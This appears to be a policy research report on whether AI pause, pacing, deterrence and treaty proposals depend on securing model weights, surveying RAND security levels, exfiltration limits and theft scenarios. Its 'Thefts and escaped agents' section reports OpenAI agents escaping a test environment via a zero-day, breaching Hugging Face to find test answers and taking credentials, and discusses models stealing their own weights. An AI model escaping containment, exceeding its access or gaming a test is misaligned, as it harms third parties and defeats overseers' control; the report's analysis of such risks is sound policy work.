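| Scher and Thiergart | Location of chips, absence of large training runs, genuine evaluations; also options for monitoring inference | An unknown copy defeats the monitoring of inference | Recommendation to start early; another party must be able to verify it |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data and code in projects that use thousands of chips for months | Mainly as a risk that verification creates | Largely outside the scope; footnotes suggest possible methods |
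| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training, chips and research | Leaks through the treaty's staff; misuse by terrorists or rogue states | Duty for the Technical Body and inspectors; only advice for states |
| Wasil and colleagues | Absence of unauthorised training runs and data centres | Not one of the two violations | Outside the two aims |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models, information security and governance of developers above a compute threshold | As a weakness that an audit could find | Duty to undergo security audits |

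## Do pause, pacing and deterrence proposals say it?

Proposals to pause or slow AI development are less precise than draft treaties, which either include a duty to protect weights or do not. Several do not specify whom they would bind. Most mention security, but few make the slowdown depend on it.

### A pause built into the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a "Compute Pause Button" of the kind that Ansari's survey mentions. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. Under the scheme, all training above a FLOP limit would have to stop. A body that several states trust would set the limit and revise it as algorithms improve.

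The button could be a licence. Each chip gets a budget of FLOP and, once that is used up, shuts down or slows severely until the authority renews the licence. The authority could renew licences automatically in normal times and refuse renewals when it wants to pause development. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that a version in firmware, the low-level software on a chip, could be ready within a year, but that well-funded attackers might defeat it. Other checks would support the licence, including chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers and audits of data centres. The audits could cover access records, tamper-proof enclosures and network separation, so an auditor would see some of the defences that also protect weights.

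Such a licence covers more than a training threshold does because it counts every operation a chip performs, including inference. Someone running a stolen model on licensed chips would use up the budget and have to request more. Whether the authority notices depends on what it requires in return. If it renews small budgets automatically, the thief can avoid notice by running the model on a small scale.

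Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training. A regulator, a treaty body or a group of safety assessors would issue the keys after judging the model's risks. This is a form of the encryption that Scher and Thiergart considered, and Al Ramiah and colleagues adopt their estimate that it would take one to five years' work. The lock is mainly meant to give a third party control over the model's release, but Al Ramiah and colleagues also list protection against theft as a benefit. They acknowledge that the lock would not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally.

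Encryption during training protects only the models that developers train on the new chips. When a pause begins, the most capable models will probably have been trained on ordinary chips, and their developers will hold copies that ordinary chips can run. Developers could encrypt those copies afterwards, but this would not secure any copies that had already left their control.

It also matters who holds the decryption keys. If a national regulator holds them, a government that other states suspect of secretly copying the model can authorise the copy itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that several parties might have to agree before anyone can decrypt a model, which would help. They also suggest watching for unauthorised public releases as a sign that someone has bypassed the encryption. This would expose a careless company, but it would probably miss an intelligence service that had stolen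 a model, because the service would be unlikely to publish it.

### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate, shared slowdown.

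Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the statement, which is only a few sentences long, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories ask for the means to slow down, so they do not specify who would do so, by how much, or what anyone would check. Nor do they mention weights, theft or models that already exist. They refer to security once, in a list of reasons to buy time: to address emerging risks, "develop security measures" and strengthen oversight. The phrase could mean defences against cyberattacks by AI systems, the protection of weights, or both. If it includes weights, the slowdown would begin before the new protections existed, and a model could be stolen in the meantime.

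In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the American think tank Institute for Progress, responded with a more specific plan. They would first define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, because a longer lead gives it more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. On this reasoning, a lead gives the United States time to slow down, and a theft of model weights could remove most of that time in a day.

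Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also ties the slowdown to the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's. They verify that it keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic has committed itself to this without waiting for others.
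- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei stresses that companies would keep training better models under pacing. They would take longer to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

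Amodei is more direct about theft than the signatories of the July statement. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his argument that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore supports restrictions on chips, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model to imitate another's outputs). Readers of his earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* have quoted him as saying that developers of advanced models must have strong security standards for their weights. Amodei thus makes much the same connection as Scher and Thiergart, but they need secure weights so that monitors can account for every copy, whereas his aim is to let the democracies slow down without being overtaken by China.

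In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. It outlined American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing itself. Security is not one of the five, though an audit could include it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's effort to lead the industry encourages others to race too. If so, the lead contributes to the problem it is supposed to give time to solve.

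Amodei also welcomed a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents. Either government could in principle use it to report a stolen model, but it is hard to imagine one doing so when the other is the most likely thief.

Political support for the third step was weak that autumn. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. This leaves slowdowns by one company or by a group of American companies. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading developers to coordinate the pace of frontier development. If this coordination kept the companies' models at about the same level, it would create a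 security problem, because a thief would need to break into only the least secure company.

Some companies have also promised to stop under certain conditions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, examines several of these promises. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, until the company has specified safeguards to match. Another framework in the study relies on withholding a model before release and provides nothing for one that is already running. Halting development prevents or delays the next version, but the existing weights stay on the company's servers, and a foreign intelligence service would particularly want a model that has just reached the highest danger level.

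### What a theft does to the lead

Suppose one developer is 12 months ahead of its only serious rival, and both normally progress at the same rate. On the day a slowdown begins, the rival steals the leader's best model. Suppose also that the rival can run the stolen model but learns nothing from it, so its own research continues from where it was. The table gives the gap, in months of normal progress, between the leader's best model and the best one the rival can run.

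| Who slows down | Gap after 6 months, no theft | Gap after 6 months, theft | Gap after 12 months, no theft | Gap after 12 months, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Leader pauses, rival continues | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pause | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Leader halves its speed, rival continues | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Both halve their speed | 12 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

In a one-sided pause, the leader could have stopped for up to a year before the rival caught up, but after the theft it cannot stop for even a day without giving up its advantage. The rival gets a better model early, but the theft breaks no pause agreement because the rival never promised not to train one. Such pauses do happen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging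 Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. A company with a long lead loses very little from a short pause, provided nobody copies its best model in the meantime.

The leader loses most from a theft when both sides pause. With no slowdown, it would train better models and recover its full lead within a year, but the agreement forbids this, so the gap stays at zero for as long as the pause lasts. The rival has a model it agreed not to train, without having broken any limit on training. The leader can either accept this or leave the agreement. A state that is behind therefore has a reason to sign and then steal, and a leader that foresees this has a reason not to sign. Two sides that start level have much less to fear from each other, although a third state outside the agreement could still steal from either and catch up while both are paused.

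If both sides halve their speed, the leader still regains its full lead after a theft, but it takes 24 months instead of 12. If only the leader slows down, which is roughly what Amodei's second step would mean for American companies facing China, the theft makes no difference to the gap by the end of the first year. By then the rival would have trained an equally good model anyway, so the theft gives it up to a year's early use. One theft is enough to cancel the lead in a mutual pause, but a slower leader keeps producing new models, each of which the thief has to steal and the leader has to protect.

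These figures probably overstate the leader's advantage. A rival could train the stolen model further or use it to speed up its own research, and in a one-sided pause no rule would stop it from doing either. It could then overtake the leader well before the end of the year. In a mutual pause, limits on post-training would restrict how much the rival could change the model, if they applied to its clusters. But the weights do not include the methods that produced them, so the rival may struggle to build a successor from scratch.

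### Sabotage in place of agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would keep to a voluntary pause. They argue that armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective.

Deterrence proposals rely on threats. If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, it already describes the position of the leading powers and needs no long negotiations.

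A state that expects an attack stops its own project. Its rivals judge whether the project is dangerous by spying on it or through inspections, which the state accepts to avoid being attacked by mistake. They can start with covert measures, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. They can then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

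Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of weights among the covert measures, alongside attacks that degrade a training run. They want developers to guard weights mainly against well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who might publish a model out of conviction. Once anyone can download a model that helps make biological weapons, nobody can recall it, and it will reach people whom threats do not deter. They worry less about theft by a rival superpower. They recommend stricter limits on access, better staff vetting, more intelligence sharing by governments, and an international ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists. Companies could also announce, truthfully or not, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief would hesitate to use the weights.

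This fits their wider aim, which is for several responsible states to have capable AI, with no single state dominant. They suggest that the superpowers compete instead over things such as chip and drone production. A theft that lets one superpower catch up with another does much less damage to this plan than to a mutual pause.

Theft does make sabotage harder when the aim is to remove a model that already exists. A training run is a good target because it needs thousands of chips, with power and cooling, to work together for months, and a fault in any of these can spoil the result. The finished model is a file that is easy to copy. A missile would destroy the copies in the building it hit, but not a backup in another city, a copy at a cloud provider or one that a foreign spy had already taken, and each of these is the whole model. To remove the model, an attacker would have to find every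 copy, including any on an unpowered, offline drive in a safe.

Destroying data centres would still limit how many copies of the model its holder could run at once, and could stop the holder from training a successor. Threats against other targets might also deter a state from using a stolen model, since whoever made the threats would not need to find the file. But sabotage can prevent a model from existing only during training, and a state that steals the finished weights has no training run of its own for rivals to notice and disrupt. A state might also steal a partly trained model, sabotage the original project and finish the training itself, without having to repeat the computation already done.

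Tolerating theft between superpowers also makes it harder to keep weights from terrorists. Each state that steals a model holds another copy that a terrorist group or a disaffected insider could take, so the model is only as secure as its worst-guarded copy. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably answer that every state has its own reasons to keep such a model from terrorists. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on dangerous weapons for similar reasons. The argument is plausible for a state that knows what it has stolen and guards it well.

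In a table of policy options, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that can withstand well-financed terrorist groups. On RAND's scale this is closest to SL3, the level for crime syndicates and insiders. They reject the stricter option, security against the "top-priority programs of the most capable nation-states", which is very close to RAND's definition of SL5. They argue that reaching it could take years of extreme effort. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would have trouble getting a security clearance. Companies would have to remove these people and move the rest to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to drive talent abroad, fail to keep the secrets, and make sabotage by rivals more likely. If such security is as hard to achieve as they say, a mutual pause between the superpowers would probably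 have to begin without it.

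## What do the highest security levels demand, and how close are developers?

RAND agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that security against the most capable states is very difficult. In its 2024 report, RAND judged that no developer could then reach SL5, and that anyone who tried would probably need help from national security agencies. Many of the measures the report lists are ordinary good practice for a company with valuable secrets, but a few needed hardware that nobody had built.

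### From attacks to levels

RAND's researchers began by compiling 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine categories, from published cases and interviews with 32 specialists. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen or guessed passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as picking up the signals that electronic equipment gives off), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail and training an agent to apply for a job at the company. Most of the methods had been used against real systems, and the researchers added a few that experts expected soon or knew from secret cases.

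The specialists then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each of the five groups of attackers was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

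A defence usually belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 4 for the group that includes crime syndicates, so defences against it begin at SL3. Training an agent to apply for a job at the company scores 1 for all of those groups, 3 for a leading state agency's routine operations and 5 for its top priorities, so defences against it begin at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are likely to be feasible only for state agencies, and a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight.

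Low scores are less reassuring than they look because attempts can be repeated. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 per cent.

The scores are also expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for treaties. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND calls its lists of measures benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Reaching a level depends on whether the attacker fails, so a developer could adopt every measure on the SL4 list without reaching SL4.

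### What a developer has to do

The table gives some of the main measures that each level adds to the one below.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few central locations, on machines with no less secure uses | A physically separate set-up with few, tightly controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that cannot output the weights |
| Access | Only through software that makes copying difficult | Only through simple, specialised hardware | Nobody works on the system alone |
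| Staff | Background checks and a programme against insider threats | Checks like those for American nuclear weapons personnel | Physical protection for people with sensitive access |
| Suppliers | As secure as the developer itself | Source-code audits for all hardware | Software from in-house teams or extremely reliable sources |
| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state attackers | A further team that searches for unknown flaws |
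| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL3 is largely about insiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account has the same access as the employee. RAND recommends preventing even authorised staff from reading the weights. Researchers can still run the model or train it further through approved programs that never return the weights. Even a program that returned one weight at a time would be unsafe, since a thief could call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

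At SL4, the attacker probably has a stock of zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker. Software alone can't be trusted against such an attacker, so the most important limits have to be in hardware. RAND also wants confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a part of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. Changes to the code that handles weights would wait at least 24 hours, so that a spy who controls several employees' accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

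SL5 adds protection against attackers who can tamper with a supplier's products, read stray electronic signals or threaten an employee's family. Training, and research that needs direct access to the weights, would take place on an isolated network. For models in everyday use, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that can run and adapt the model but cannot output its weights. Similar devices already protect the internet's most important encryption keys. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models and listed many unsolved design problems, including how to move weights between chips during training.

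A layer of defence counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. If an attacker had an even chance of breaching each independent layer, two layers would stop three attacks in four, and eight would stop 255 in 256. Real layers are rarely independent, because one administrator or supplier may have access to several.

RAND concludes that some of these efforts may take years. In its coverage of the report, the trade news site SecurityWeek estimated five years, which from 2024 would mean 2029, and gave the special hardware and the isolated networks as examples.

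### How slowly must data leave?

A limit on outgoing data shows how security can hold even after an intruder has got in. A one-terabyte file contains eight trillion bits, and

time to copy = size in bits ÷ permitted bits per second.

At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours. The table shows how that time grows as the permitted rate falls. Its last three rows convert RAND's example limits into constant rates for a model of this size.

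| Permitted outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 152 kilobits per second (SL5: 50 GB a month) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 12.7 kilobits per second (SL4: 5% of the weights a year) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 2.5 kilobits per second (SL3: 1% of the weights a year) | 100 years | 10 years |

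The SL5 limit looks the weakest because it covers more ways for data to leave. At SL3, the limit applies to only one kind of access, researchers running their own code on the weights. At SL4, it applies to every continuous connection, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables that cannot carry more. The SL5 limit also includes disks that people carry out of the building. Each disk needs approval from several people and can hold at most a hundredth of the model.

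The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work well with only four bits per weight, and in a model with many specialised sub-networks, stealing a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file, and to base the limit on that smaller size. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent a year would then be 5 GB instead of 50 GB.

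One of RAND's example limits on data access would be too loose for a one-terabyte model. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each take out 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. A single researcher could then remove 12 GB a year, more than 1 per cent of the model, and a thief who controlled all 50 accounts could copy the whole file in 20 months.

The acceptable leak rate also depends on the agreement. In normal times, a model that takes two years to leak will probably be out of date by the time the last part arrives. During a mutual pause, it would still be one of the best in the world, so the limit has to be strict enough that leaking the whole model would take longer than the pause.

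Some of the specialists RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on what the developer does with the model. At about four bytes of text per token, the SL4 limit allows roughly 400 tokens per second. That might be enough for a research team but not for a public service, since even 16 chips can produce more than twice as much.

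The method works because weights are so large. A megabyte of source code could be sent out under the SL4 limit in about ten minutes, so a developer could keep its best model secure and still lose the techniques needed to train another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such techniques.

### Two plans for reaching SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first attempt to turn SL5 into a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI developers, produced it so that developers would be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft, version 0.1, covers only what needs years of preparation, such as buildings and chips. It is designed for defense against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1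 billion and the infrastructure of a state.

In the draft's design, the developer works on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Researchers, or AI models that do research, run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network and get only the model's output from the enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. The draft gives no figure for this limit, which developers are to base on the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

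The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Shielding would block radio signals, staff could not bring in wireless devices, and two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Data sent between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

This design's network has no public services, so it suits a company that is close to automating its own AI research and no longer depends on selling access to its best model. A company that wanted to sell a model at SL5 would need something like RAND's tamper-proof devices. Models already on sale when a treaty begins are a difficult case, because moving them into an enclave would mean withdrawing them from customers.

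Training across several sites would also be difficult. The sites would have to exchange far more data than the limit allows, so staff would carry the data between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, part of the protection for data in use depends on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers generally do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Two years earlier, RAND found a similar weakness in the previous generation of chips. Fixing this takes years because chipmakers have to plan such features early in a design. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help,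 and they know of no reliable way to detect incoming data designed to corrupt a model.

The draft is useful to a developer planning a data centre, but an inspector could not yet use it to decide whether a developer has reached SL5. It lets the developer set important values and omits many controls that SL5 needs.

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will invest too little in security on their own, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on others and because a company that spends heavily may fall behind rivals that do not. He wants the American government to develop the tools now and decide later whether to require their use.

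Nevo's plan begins with a feasibility study and small prototype data centres, which would run models but not pre-train them. Full-scale data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy.

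The prototypes could also house models in an emergency, if they turn out to be dangerous only after training. States that agreed to a pause at short notice would need somewhere like this to keep the models they already had.

### Where developers stand

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have begun on SL4, while some were much further behind. She based this on her contacts with the companies and stressed that nobody states it publicly. Through the task force she is in a good position to judge, though she was also arguing for more investment.

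Her estimate may even be generous. She said in the talk that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, but RAND's benchmark for SL2 already requires that weights be stored only on servers.

Published safety policies show what companies have promised, though a company may do more or less than it promises. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI made no specific security commitments for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was describing the 2025 versions of these policies, which the companies may have changed since.

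In March 2026, the task force, which included people from the leading developers, was still trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It is therefore very unlikely that any of these developers had reached SL5 by the end of 2026.

SL4 is harder to judge. RAND asks for confidential computing at this level only "when available", and wants it to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues say commercial chipmakers do not promise that resistance. A developer might meet the other requirements by the end of 2026, but it would need to move its weights into separate set-ups, restrict every connection and employ a security team of about 100. These are large changes for companies that were mostly between SL2 and SL3 in mid-2025.

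A company's security should be judged by whether a capable attacker fails to breach it, not by the company's claims. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that an elite, well-funded outside team try to break in, with full access to the system's design and an employee's login. At SL4, the team should also have experience of foreign intelligence services. A company that publishes its security measures without the results of such a test has not shown that they work.

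### Thefts and escaped agents

RAND counted two leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral. Both became known because copies appeared online, and an intelligence service would avoid posting copies. RAND notes that state intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of public reports of state thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

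Some public accusations of theft refer to distillation. In July 2026, senior American officials accused Chinese companies of "stealing" American models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. It is unclear how much of the ability of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted the dispute, came from distilling Claude and ChatGPT. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers transfer records of one model's reasoning to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. Neither case involved copying weights, and securing the weights would not have prevented either, because distillation needs only the outputs that customers pay for.

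The July attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to containment. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* describes how the models got out. Their test environment had a single link to the outside, a program for installing software packages. The models found a zero-day in that program and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

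On the way, they also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained hundreds of stored secrets (in computing, usually passwords and access keys) from OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that Hugging Face said the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

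None of these accounts mentions stolen weights. An AI agent can act on the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, because only text and commands have to travel in and out. To steal its own weights, an agent would also have to reach the machines that store them and send out a very large file. The limits on outgoing data would slow it down as much as they would a human thief. Thiergart and colleagues class such a model as an insider threat and think that defences against states would largely work against it too, though their first draft has no measures specifically for it.

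Even so, the incident is a bad sign for weight security. Stolen passwords are one of the most common ways to reach protected files, and the agents obtained some inside the company that developed the agents. The breach also began at a software link of the kind that RAND would replace with simple hardware at SL4 and that the draft SL5 standard would remove.

It also suggests that the measures for each level may already be out of date. RAND based its scores on what attackers could do in 2024, when it treated a large supply of zero-days as an advantage of states. It warned that some scores could change substantially. If criminals can use AI models to find zero-days, a developer with every measure on the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer be able to stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

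## How much security does each kind of proposal need?

Some proposals for compute-based rules can work with security below SL4. The claim that all of them need SL4 or SL5 generalises from one situation, in which rival states have agreed to stop and one of them already has a model that the other must not get. If the claim were true, few of these rules could start soon. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that security assessments still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 in December 2026.

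Some developers already match protection to what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which recommends security level 2 for models that help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. It recommends level 4 because anyone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond the others listed.

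The framework also weighs security against the burden it places on innovation. It recommends security level 2 (SL2) for models skilled at cyberattacks and notes that well-resourced states might want them, but SL2 would not stop a state. A level chosen from capability and the burden on innovation can therefore be too low to stop the likely thief.

### Four questions

The level that a proposal needs depends on four things:

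- whether a model already exists that is too dangerous to spread;
- who is likely to steal it: a party to the agreement, a state outside it, or a criminal group;
- how long the protection must last;
- whether anyone can already download comparable weights.

Which models are too dangerous to let spread depends on the proposal's purpose. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if, with or without modification, it can cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to develop another model that could. This test is sensible for a rule meant to prevent catastrophes. But if a pause is meant to keep two rivals in balance, a model is too dangerous to let spread as soon as it is clearly better than the thief's own models.

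The minimum security level depends on who is likely to steal the weights, because only SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit from selling access to a stolen model, since companies with far more chips would undercut the price. This may give criminals less reason to steal weights, though they could still use a stolen model for their own attacks.

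RAND excludes published models from its analysis because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. Securing a secret model that is no better than a published one also has little value, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### A halt that begins early enough

Security matters least if a halt begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty for this case. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett co-wrote, similarly argues that authorities can prevent a model from spreading by preventing its training. The paper also lists further measures, including weight security, publication limits, and models that run only on particular hardware.

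Barnett gives another reason to act early, besides how few chips a finished model needs to run. Deleting a dangerous model would not reassure other states, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions, and the developer is better placed than any outsider to keep one. Barnett rates the creation of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

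If no such model exists, SL2 or SL3 is probably enough for the halt itself. A thief would get a model that the parties are willing to let people use, and the limits on training would restrict what the thief could turn it into. Companies would still want to protect their investment, but the agreement would not depend on whether they succeeded.

It is hard to know whether the halt is early enough. Barnett warns that there is no clear point of no return, and that governments may recognise a dangerous threshold only after passing it. RAND suggests that developers could apply strong protection by default to potentially risky models until somebody has assessed them. If a halt followed this advice, the newest models would need more than SL3 at first, and the requirement could be relaxed for those that turned out to be harmless.

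### Has 2026 closed the early case?

The evidence on cyber capabilities makes the early case harder to defend. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. American officials also claimed, according to Free Press Journal, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software able to break certain encryption standards that protect financial systems, communications and sensitive national security information.

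The encryption claim is the most serious for weight security, if a stolen model could produce such software again. But it is unclear how much of the work the models did unaided. A thief who took only the weights might have to repeat a long and expensive effort, and sixteen chips would allow only a few dozen attempts at once.

A model's ability to do AI research may matter more than its ability to hack. Barnett's definition includes models that substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Amodei said in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which suggests that Anthropic's models are close to meeting that definition. Whether they do depends on how much help counts as substantial, and Amodei has a commercial interest in his company's models appearing capable.

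None of these findings concerns biological weapons, where a theft could do more lasting damage. Software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it, but Google DeepMind's framework notes that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are difficult to build. To settle the early case on biological grounds, an institute would have to show that a model helps people make a weapon they could not otherwise make. It would also have to test the model without safeguards, since a thief can remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that stolen weights carry much the same risks as published ones, but possibly without any of the precautions that a developer takes before publication.

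Barnett still considered the question open. In August, he described a halt that would let people keep running existing models because these were not catastrophically dangerous, though he thought developers might soon build models that were. He published this before the reports about encryption.

The early case can therefore still be made for older models, and by anyone who counts only direct catastrophes. For the newest models it has become a gamble. A government that began a halt in late 2026 assuming SL3 was enough would be relying on a judgement about those models' cyber and research abilities that the public evidence does not support.

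### When anyone can download a comparable model

Even a dangerous model may no longer need security once the weights of an equally capable model are published. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and that China will have a model as good as Claude Mythos within months. Most Chinese companies publish their best models. If this continues, protecting the weights of Mythos will keep its capabilities scarce for about half a year.

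The estimate is an average over dozens of tests, so the gap may be much wider for a particular dangerous skill. The need for security depends on whether a public model can do the specific thing that makes the secret one dangerous.

Gomes argues that no single country can contain open weights, because the files are easy to copy and cross borders freely. By 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free tools let people run compressed versions on home computers. He concludes that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive users to places with less oversight. This is a strong argument against guarding a model whose equivalent is already public, but a much weaker one against guarding the newest closed models, which have no public equivalent yet.

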